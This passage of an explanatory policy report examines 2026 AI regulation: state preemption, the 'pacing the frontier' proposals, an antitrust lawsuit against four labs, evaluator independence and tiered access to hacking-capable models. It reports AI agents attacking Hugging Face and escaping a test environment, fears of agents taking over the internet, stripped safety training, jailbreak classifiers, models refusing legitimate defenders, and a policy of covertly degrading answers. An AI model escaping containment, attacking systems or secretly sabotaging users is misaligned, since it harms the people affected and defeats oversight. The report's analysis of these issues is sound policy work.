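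The Trump administration then tried something similar without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In June 2026 a draft House bill proposed a three-year freeze on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and initially barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors published a revised outline that would preserve stricter state laws.

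The tech companies' trade group CCIA argues for a single national standard partly on behalf of small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in December that inconsistent state rules could cost small businesses particularly heavily. This is a reasonable argument about rules that apply to everyone, such as age checks, but a much weaker one against laws like SB 53, which hardly affect small businesses. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes.

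### Rules that became weaker

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress, but several state rules became weaker or disappeared. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Instead of audits, the final law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Tech Newsday reports that OpenAI has supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm.

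Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In Utah, a Republican's AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Protecting small firms was therefore a weak reason to oppose it.

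These cases fit what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or removed, better than they fit Andreessen's account, in which incumbents use regulation to protect themselves. They don't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. In Colorado an AI company clearly acted to stop the law, but the Justice Department also sued, and legislators may have had their own doubts. In Utah the known pressure came from the White House. Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, although he had also heard from the companies. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show in each case that the stronger rule would have served the public better.

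The record gives less support to the other versions of the charge. Whether company leaders privately disbelieve their own warnings can't be determined from letters and donations. Self-serving preferences are easier to find, especially in OpenAI's request that California accept commitments the company had already made. The American laws mostly exempt small developers, and SB 53 leaves open developers free to publish, which weakens the claim that the laws entrench large companies. But SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so a fall in the number of new firms or open releases might not be visible yet.

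## Were the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI a bid for a cartel?

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for slower progress, which laws like SB 53 don't impose. They said they needed time to make their models safe. But rivals who slow down together may also be forming a cartel, a group that agrees to limit competition among its members. The charge of self-interest is more plausible here than it was for SB 53, because a joint slowdown could save the leaders a great deal of money even if it made nobody safer.

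### What the companies and their employees proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development, with compliance checks. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent it. In July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

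Dario Amodei turned this complaint into a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

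Amodei wanted frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and someone arguing that the proposal was a bid for a cartel could cite that phrase as evidence.

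On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table follows Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which reports that the law would cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally and release it, and make them disclose serious incidents |
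| Testing and audits | Have the government, or outsiders it approves, test models, and let officials block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent assessors access close to an employee's |
| Speed limit | Make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and let the regulator extend the wait |
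| Pacing | Let officials block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security |

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own statement the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

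perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

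The two plans differ most in who decides. Amodei would give officials the power to stop a company. Altman and Brockman want standards shared by the developers, and they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their plan is therefore closer to a private agreement among competitors.

### Could the leaders just slow down alone?

On 13 September, David Sacks answered Amodei's first essay. He argued that the leading companies could slow down on their own without relief from antitrust (competition) law, and that they should not police firms behind the frontier.

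This is a serious objection. If Amodei thinks models like his could soon take over the internet, he has reason to hold back Anthropic's models whatever OpenAI does. A company that holds back alone isn't forming a cartel. Firms behind the frontier don't yet have the models that worry him, so restricting those firms may do more for the leaders' profits than for public safety. OpenAI paused some of its training that month and Anthropic later postponed training its next model, which also supports Sacks's first point.

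However, slowing down can be expensive for a company that does it alone, and it doesn't stop a competitor from building the dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies would each make $10 billion in profit if both waited. Rushing costs a company $2 billion but takes $5 billion in profit from a rival that waits.

| What the companies do | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
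|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| A rushes, B waits | $13 billion | $5 billion |
| A waits, B rushes | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Both rush | $8 billion | $8 billion |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each earns $8 billion. If they agreed to wait, each would earn $10 billion. A company that cares only about money would want that agreement, and so would one that sincerely fears the next model, because it can't afford to be careful alone. So we can't tell from the proposal itself which kind of company made it.

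A third company that refused to join could take customers from both, so the leaders would want to bind it too. That supports Sacks's suspicion about policing other firms. But there is also a safety reason to include close followers. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A firm whose models are harmless now could have one as dangerous as the leaders' within months. Rules tied to a model's capability would cover that firm only once its model reached that level. Amodei's fifth principle works this way, but "near the frontier" could cover many other companies, depending on how legislators defined it.

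The speed limit could even help followers. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower, and both produce a new generation of models every six months. If a 75-day wait delayed each of the leader's generations by the full 75 days and the follower didn't have to wait, the follower would catch up within two generations. In practice the leader would lose less time, because it could keep working with its older models. If both companies had to wait, the leader would keep its advantage. Whether the rule entrenches the leaders therefore depends largely on whether it covers only models that advance the frontier.

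Open-weight developers can wait before using a new model for research, but once they publish its weights, anyone can use it to build a successor. A strict speed limit could therefore require them to delay publication too. Closed developers could sell access to their models during the wait, as long as they could stop customers from using those models to develop new ones.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

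Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself. For many other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to improve products more slowly doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it can hurt customers much as a price rise does. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI subscription gets less for her money if the model would have been better without the pact.

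Good intentions are a poor defence in competition law. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry couldn't exempt itself. European regulators have also punished agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

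The AI companies have lawful options. Each can slow down on its own, and they can jointly ask Congress to make everyone slow down, since American courts protect lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor. They can also do some safety work together. An agreement on how to test for dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than one on when to train the next model.

Amodei's plan for a law is therefore not legally a cartel, though it could still be regulatory capture. His September proposal was riskier, as he recognised. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". President Trump, whom Tom's Hardware quotes as calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", was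 unlikely to help.

### The lawsuit

Four consumers who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country, and are asking for a court order against the agreement and damages of three times their losses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

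The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They rely on a series of public statements:

- On 12 September Amodei proposed coordination and said it would need a waiver. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.
- On 14 September Altman wrote that his company could begin without a new law or any relief from antitrust rules.
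- On 15 September Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they might be breaking the law and went ahead anyway. They also date the coordination to the July statement, which Tom's Hardware describes as signed by the leading labs. If that statement was "Pacing the Frontier", employees signed it, so it is weak evidence of what their companies agreed to.

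The suit doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the plaintiffs can win without showing that anyone lied about AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. He and his clients don't mind the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption, but they object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

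The public statements are the most interesting evidence, but they may not be enough to prove an agreement, because four executives can all believe the industry should slow down without promising each other to do it. Lehane's confirmation suggests more than shared opinions, but his company could have been working with the others only on tests or security. The plaintiffs also need to show that customers were harmed, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models.

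The case is at an early stage. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split from the other defendants and move its dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That ruling was procedural and doesn't indicate whether the companies broke the law.

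### Is METR independent?

Embedded evaluators could make it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse, if the evaluators are independent. In his September essay, Amodei gives METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. Critics say METR is too close to the industry to evaluate it independently.

METR said in 2025 that AI companies didn't pay it for its evaluations, though they gave it free access to models and computing credits. It has relied on donations, including a large 2024 grant through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR needs the free access to do its work, though these ties don't make it a subsidiary of the companies.

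METR's donors could also have a conflict of interest if they own part of an AI company. Someone with shares in Anthropic might profit if METR were gentle with Anthropic and strict with its rivals. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety research, has invested in Anthropic, but that isn't evidence that METR has a donor with such a stake. To show that it does, a critic would have to trace a grant to METR from a particular donor and find that donor's stake. American charities publish tax returns but can usually leave out their donors' names. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so their returns are a better place to look, although a pooled grant can still hide who provided the money.

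METR has shown some willingness to embarrass the companies. In August it published an investigation, which Amodei cites in his essay, of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But an evaluator working under a voluntary arrangement can see only what the company lets it see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says the companies aren't giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. A regulator that chose the evaluators, paid them and guaranteed their access would reduce these problems, though many people qualified for the work would still be former employees of AI companies or hope to work for one.

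### What the delays cost

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model in November. It postponed the start to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. According to Mynavi News, the company had also moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from work on training and running its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

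Anthropic also began to test a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may use the model for safety research but not for research into making the next model more capable. The wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, and the company can drop it at any time.

These measures probably cost Anthropic something, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. If the next model would have brought in an extra $1 billion a month, losing six weeks of those sales would cost about $1.5 billion. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and it could use some of the chips reserved for training to serve more customers. The staff it moved to security also protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. A company with no interest in public safety might have done some of this anyway.

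OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had "a real competitive cost", but it doesn't give a figure. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again, so the company had reason to pause even if it worried only about lawsuits and its reputation. Anthropic's delay is slightly better evidence of sincerity because, if Amodei's account is right, no incident forced it.

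Anthropic also had new shareholders to impress when Amodei published his second essay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Before the listing, it had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Such warnings also protect a company against later complaints from shareholders that they weren't told. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the essay. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or that the proposed law would help Anthropic, but one day's trading after a volatile first week can't show why they bought.

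The essay also worked as an advertisement. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

Earlier in November, Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Critics can reasonably ask how dangerous the situation is if the company keeps launching such models. But the launches are also evidence against a working cartel, which would try to limit them. They are consistent with Amodei's plan, since he had always said he wanted to slow progress, not stop it.

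### Which facts would separate the motives

Some details of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as a bid to protect Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every regulation. A company writing a law for its own convenience would probably ask for the opposite, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it asked California to accept commitments it had already made elsewhere. Amodei also wants officials to have the power to block models, even though the government had used export law only months earlier to make Anthropic switch off two of its own. A clear legal procedure might protect Anthropic from another sudden order, but the power could also seriously harm the company.

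Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. If he is right, satisfying a safety law without changing much may be easier for the company than its proposals suggest.

Future decisions could provide better evidence than any of the statements made so far.

| What to watch | What would suggest a concern for safety | What would suggest a wish to limit competition |
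|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training plans in January 2027 | It waits longer because its security still falls short, even as rivals move ahead | It starts on schedule although its own safety targets remain unmet |
| The details of a pacing law | It accepts strict duties for leaders and light ones for followers | It asks for equal waits for followers, or duties that open developers can't meet |
| A regulator blocks one of its models | It complies, or disputes the facts but not the power | It attacks the power after supporting its use against others |
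| Internal messages about slowing down | Staff discuss dangers and how to reduce them | Staff discuss savings, prices and how to hold back rivals |

Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay pretraining again if its safety and security aren't good enough in January. Because Anthropic sets its own targets, an embedded evaluator would have to report whether the company met them. If the judge in the lawsuit lets the main claims go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand relevant documents from all four companies, including messages executives sent each other in the weeks before Amodei's first essay.

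## Can access be widened while dangerous uses are limited?

Slowing the next generation of models would not settle who may use existing ones. Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to keep these widely available while making attacks harder. The table compares the main approaches by how much ordinary use they leave unrestricted, how much dangerous use they could stop and who would be in charge.

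| Approach | Ordinary access it preserves | Dangerous use it could stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests for the most capable models | Nearly all, unless a model poses a serious danger | Use of models that testers find too dangerous | A government agency, relying on independent evaluators |
| Stricter rules for publishing weights | Hosted use, and the weights of models that stay safe after tampering | Use of altered copies | Mostly the developer |
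| Access tiers based on capability | Full for weak models, little for the strongest | Anonymous use of the strongest models | A regulator or standards body |
| Public models with some skills blocked | Most use outside the blocked subjects | Attacks that need the blocked skills | The developer, sometimes under government pressure |

### Testing the most capable models

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes compulsory testing for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, lead to a loss of human control, or automate research that could make these dangers worse. They would publish a summary of the results and show their full risk report to at least one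 independent evaluator, which could publicly disagree with it.

A company might choose the least demanding evaluator it can find. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, where the stakes are high, randomly assign the best ones to developers. This would also reduce the doubts about METR's independence, since METR could no longer lose work by displeasing a company.

The plan would leave most ordinary access alone, but it would also exempt a start-up with $300 million in revenue and a research budget of $700 million, even if its model were as dangerous as those of the leading companies. That exemption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement for Anthropic a month later, which called for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". He also welcomed industry proposals with a better rule, which would exempt start-ups and universities only for their less capable models.

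The other gap is that the evaluator would review a company's latest risk report, which might be months old, and would not have to approve each new model before release. An agency could later order the company to restrict a dangerous model. That works if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it is too late if the weights have been published. Amodei's November plan would fill this gap by letting officials block a release.

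### Stricter rules for open weights

An open-weight model can pass a test and become dangerous afterwards, because users can change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before publishing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to judge the most dangerous version they can produce. A skill that is tolerable in a hosted model may then be too dangerous to publish. They sort models into three zones:

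- green, where even an altered copy would be acceptable and the developer may publish the weights;
- yellow, where the developer offers the model only in stages, through its own servers or to approved users;
- red, where the developer suspends the release.

The zone depends partly on how well society could withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable once hospitals and software companies have better defences. That is reasonable, but it leaves a great deal to the developer's judgement. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, would be assessing its own models.

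Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3, the model that had almost caught up with American ones at hacking. Vetted security partners tested it first, and then other customers got hosted access. Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, though nobody outside the company had the power to order a longer wait.

The most promising safeguard for open weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained this way are far better at resisting later attempts to train them for harm, and studies found no loss on unrelated tasks. A user can still give the model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to a collection of documents. Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model that developers could withhold when publishing the rest. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small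 scale. Both methods probably work better for biology than for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program is so similar to ordinary programming.

### Access by tiers

Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, with regulators or a standards body deciding who may use each. Anyone could use and download Tier 1 models, which are for learning. Tier 2 is for research and business, and its users would register and identify themselves as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, in Tier 3, and nobody could download them.

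Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the field it works in (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). The highest score decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

A fairly weak model could therefore fall into Tier 3 if it acts for long periods without supervision, which makes sense after the break-in at Hugging Face.

This proposal would reduce public access the most. Kimi K3 would probably belong in Tier 3, so the accountancy offices could no longer run it on a host of their choice, and a tenant could not ask it about her eviction. Toh and Jain admit that restricting the frontier concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish anyway. They compare their standards body to the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols. Those protocols are voluntary, but a body that decides who may use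 the best AI needs the power to refuse people.

Tiered access also applies to each model as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead released powerful models to the public with certain skills blocked for everyone except approved users.

### Who got Claude Mythos

Nolan (2026) reported in April that Anthropic first gave Mythos to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms because it feared that a public release would lead to large-scale attacks. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

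| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and a few partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both new models after the US government's order |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
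| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the partners it added in June. They had to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a small number of places, because fixing widely used software protects people who never use the model. Anthropic says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

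But the first group included few power, water or healthcare organisations. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. If the number were 200,000, the 200 or so partners would be 0.1% of it. Fortune (2026) describes the programme as invitation-only, which favours organisations that Anthropic already knows. When the government relaxed its order on 26 June, foreign partners and many American ones still had to wait for Mythos 5.

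The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after the first restricted release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable and pass suspicious ones to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made them block many requests that are probably harmless. After the June order, it trained a stricter classifier, which it says stops the reported trick over 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary coding more often. Most people therefore got nearly all of the new model quickly, but defenders outside the programme did not get the part they needed, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

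### Who got GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test those capabilities before releasing the model.

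On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that a broad release of Astra was coming, but that only a limited group of testers would get its full power (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). It did not disclose who the testers were or how it would choose them (El Balad, *OpenAI تكشف تفاصيل Astra.. ذكاء اصطناعي قادر على اكتشاف ثغرات غير معروفة*). Anthropic had at least described the kind of organisation it wanted.

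At launch, ordinary users could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to review code for security flaws but not to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, would eventually get more access.

OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August because many defenders found that the leading models kept refusing their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approved defenders could now join one of two tiers. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that some members received GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse risky tasks. The new partners included IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, which planned to use the models to protect their customers.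 A small hospital might therefore benefit without joining if it can pay one of these firms.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that commercial models can refuse security tests even when the tester has a contract and written permission. The law firm therefore favours tiered access with real accountability. It adds that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran with fewer restrictions than the models the company's defenders could use.

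### Sharing power without publishing everything

A fixed delay between closed and open release would give defenders time to repair flaws without keeping the weights closed permanently. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers with early access repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If the developer publishes the weights after six months, 125 flaws remain for attackers to find. If it waits a year, about 16 remain. The developer can also sell hosted access during the delay, which helps it recover training costs before other hosts push the price down.

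The delay helps much less against a dangerous virus, unless governments use the time to build physical defences. Its benefit also depends on competitors waiting, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Public computing would help researchers who don't want to work for an AI company. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for a research commons with public and charitable money, access to the best models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, make a similar proposal and stress that it need not involve publishing weights, since trusted researchers could examine a closed model's internal workings under secure conditions. They complain that companies now choose who gets access, what can be studied and how much becomes public.

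Limited scale is a problem. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips of roughly the same class as the H100, which give it about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI used in late 2025. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Researchers using the commons could test the companies' claims and improve open models, but they would be unlikely to train a rival to Astra. Asawa and Gonzalez also want AI companies to contribute, which could make the new institutions dependent on the firms they are supposed to check.

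Competition law can limit AI companies' power without restricting anyone's access. An authority could block a merger, or require a company to let users move their conversations to a rival. But competition law doesn't directly address dangerous uses, and it is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025.

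Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without making them get a regulator's permission. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent for a company whose open-weight model enables a large attack. Even if courts held the developer responsible, the threat would be weak for smaller firms. A company worth $200 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay at most 2% of it. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for nuclear power stations, but an insurer might refuse to cover what strangers do with published weights. Strict liability could then stop law-abiding companies from releasing weights openly.

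### Speeding up the defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would put more effort into making attacks fail. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up work on defences such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He argues that where defence is easy, people have less need for a powerful protector who decides who is dangerous.

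By the earlier arithmetic, if better defences cut the share of attempts that succeed from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, ten times as many people could have the capability with no increase in risk. These defences also work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends many of the same defences, along with replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Private owners have too little reason to pay for such defences. A landlord who installs better ventilation protects everyone his tenants meet, but those people don't pay him. The policy paper also says that plans for AI systems that escape human control are less developed.

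### Who checks the people in charge?

A government can enforce compulsory tests only on developers it has power over. Amodei wants China to take part, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. DeepSeek and Z.ai have written rules for themselves, but no treaty requires them to follow those rules. The best available safeguard is probably for testers in several countries to run the same published tests and compare results, since neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to trust the other's tests alone. A country could also forbid companies on its territory from hosting untested models, though an attacker could rent machines elsewhere.

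Thresholds based on computing power go out of date quickly. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years. It would fall below Anthropic's threshold while being just as dangerous. Anthropic proposes a yearly review and, eventually, thresholds based on what a model can do. A deadline would make the review harder to ignore, because the threshold would expire unless officials renewed or replaced it.

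Whoever grants access also gains power over everyone who needs it. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Officials can also be vague about their reasons. When the government lifted its June order, the Commerce Secretary wrote that it had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A company can't tell from that word what it has to fix, or whether its rivals have to meet the same standard.

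Published criteria for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, would help. Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. Officials could use the scale to decide when to act, but independent experts should have a say in it because it would be used to judge the companies' own models.

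Anthropic's June framework also suggests several limits on the agency that would block models. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need a court's approval, with temporary orders for emergencies. These protections are better than the ones Anthropic had in June.

Buterin suggested a different limit in 2025. As a last resort, he would let international bodies cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need approval from three such bodies every week. Each approval would apply to all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a single rival.

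That kind of equal treatment isn't possible with Mythos or Astra, because somebody has to choose which defenders may use them. The developer could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent body hear appeals. A hospital under attack would need an answer within hours, so a national cybersecurity agency with staff on duty at night would be a better choice for that body than a court.
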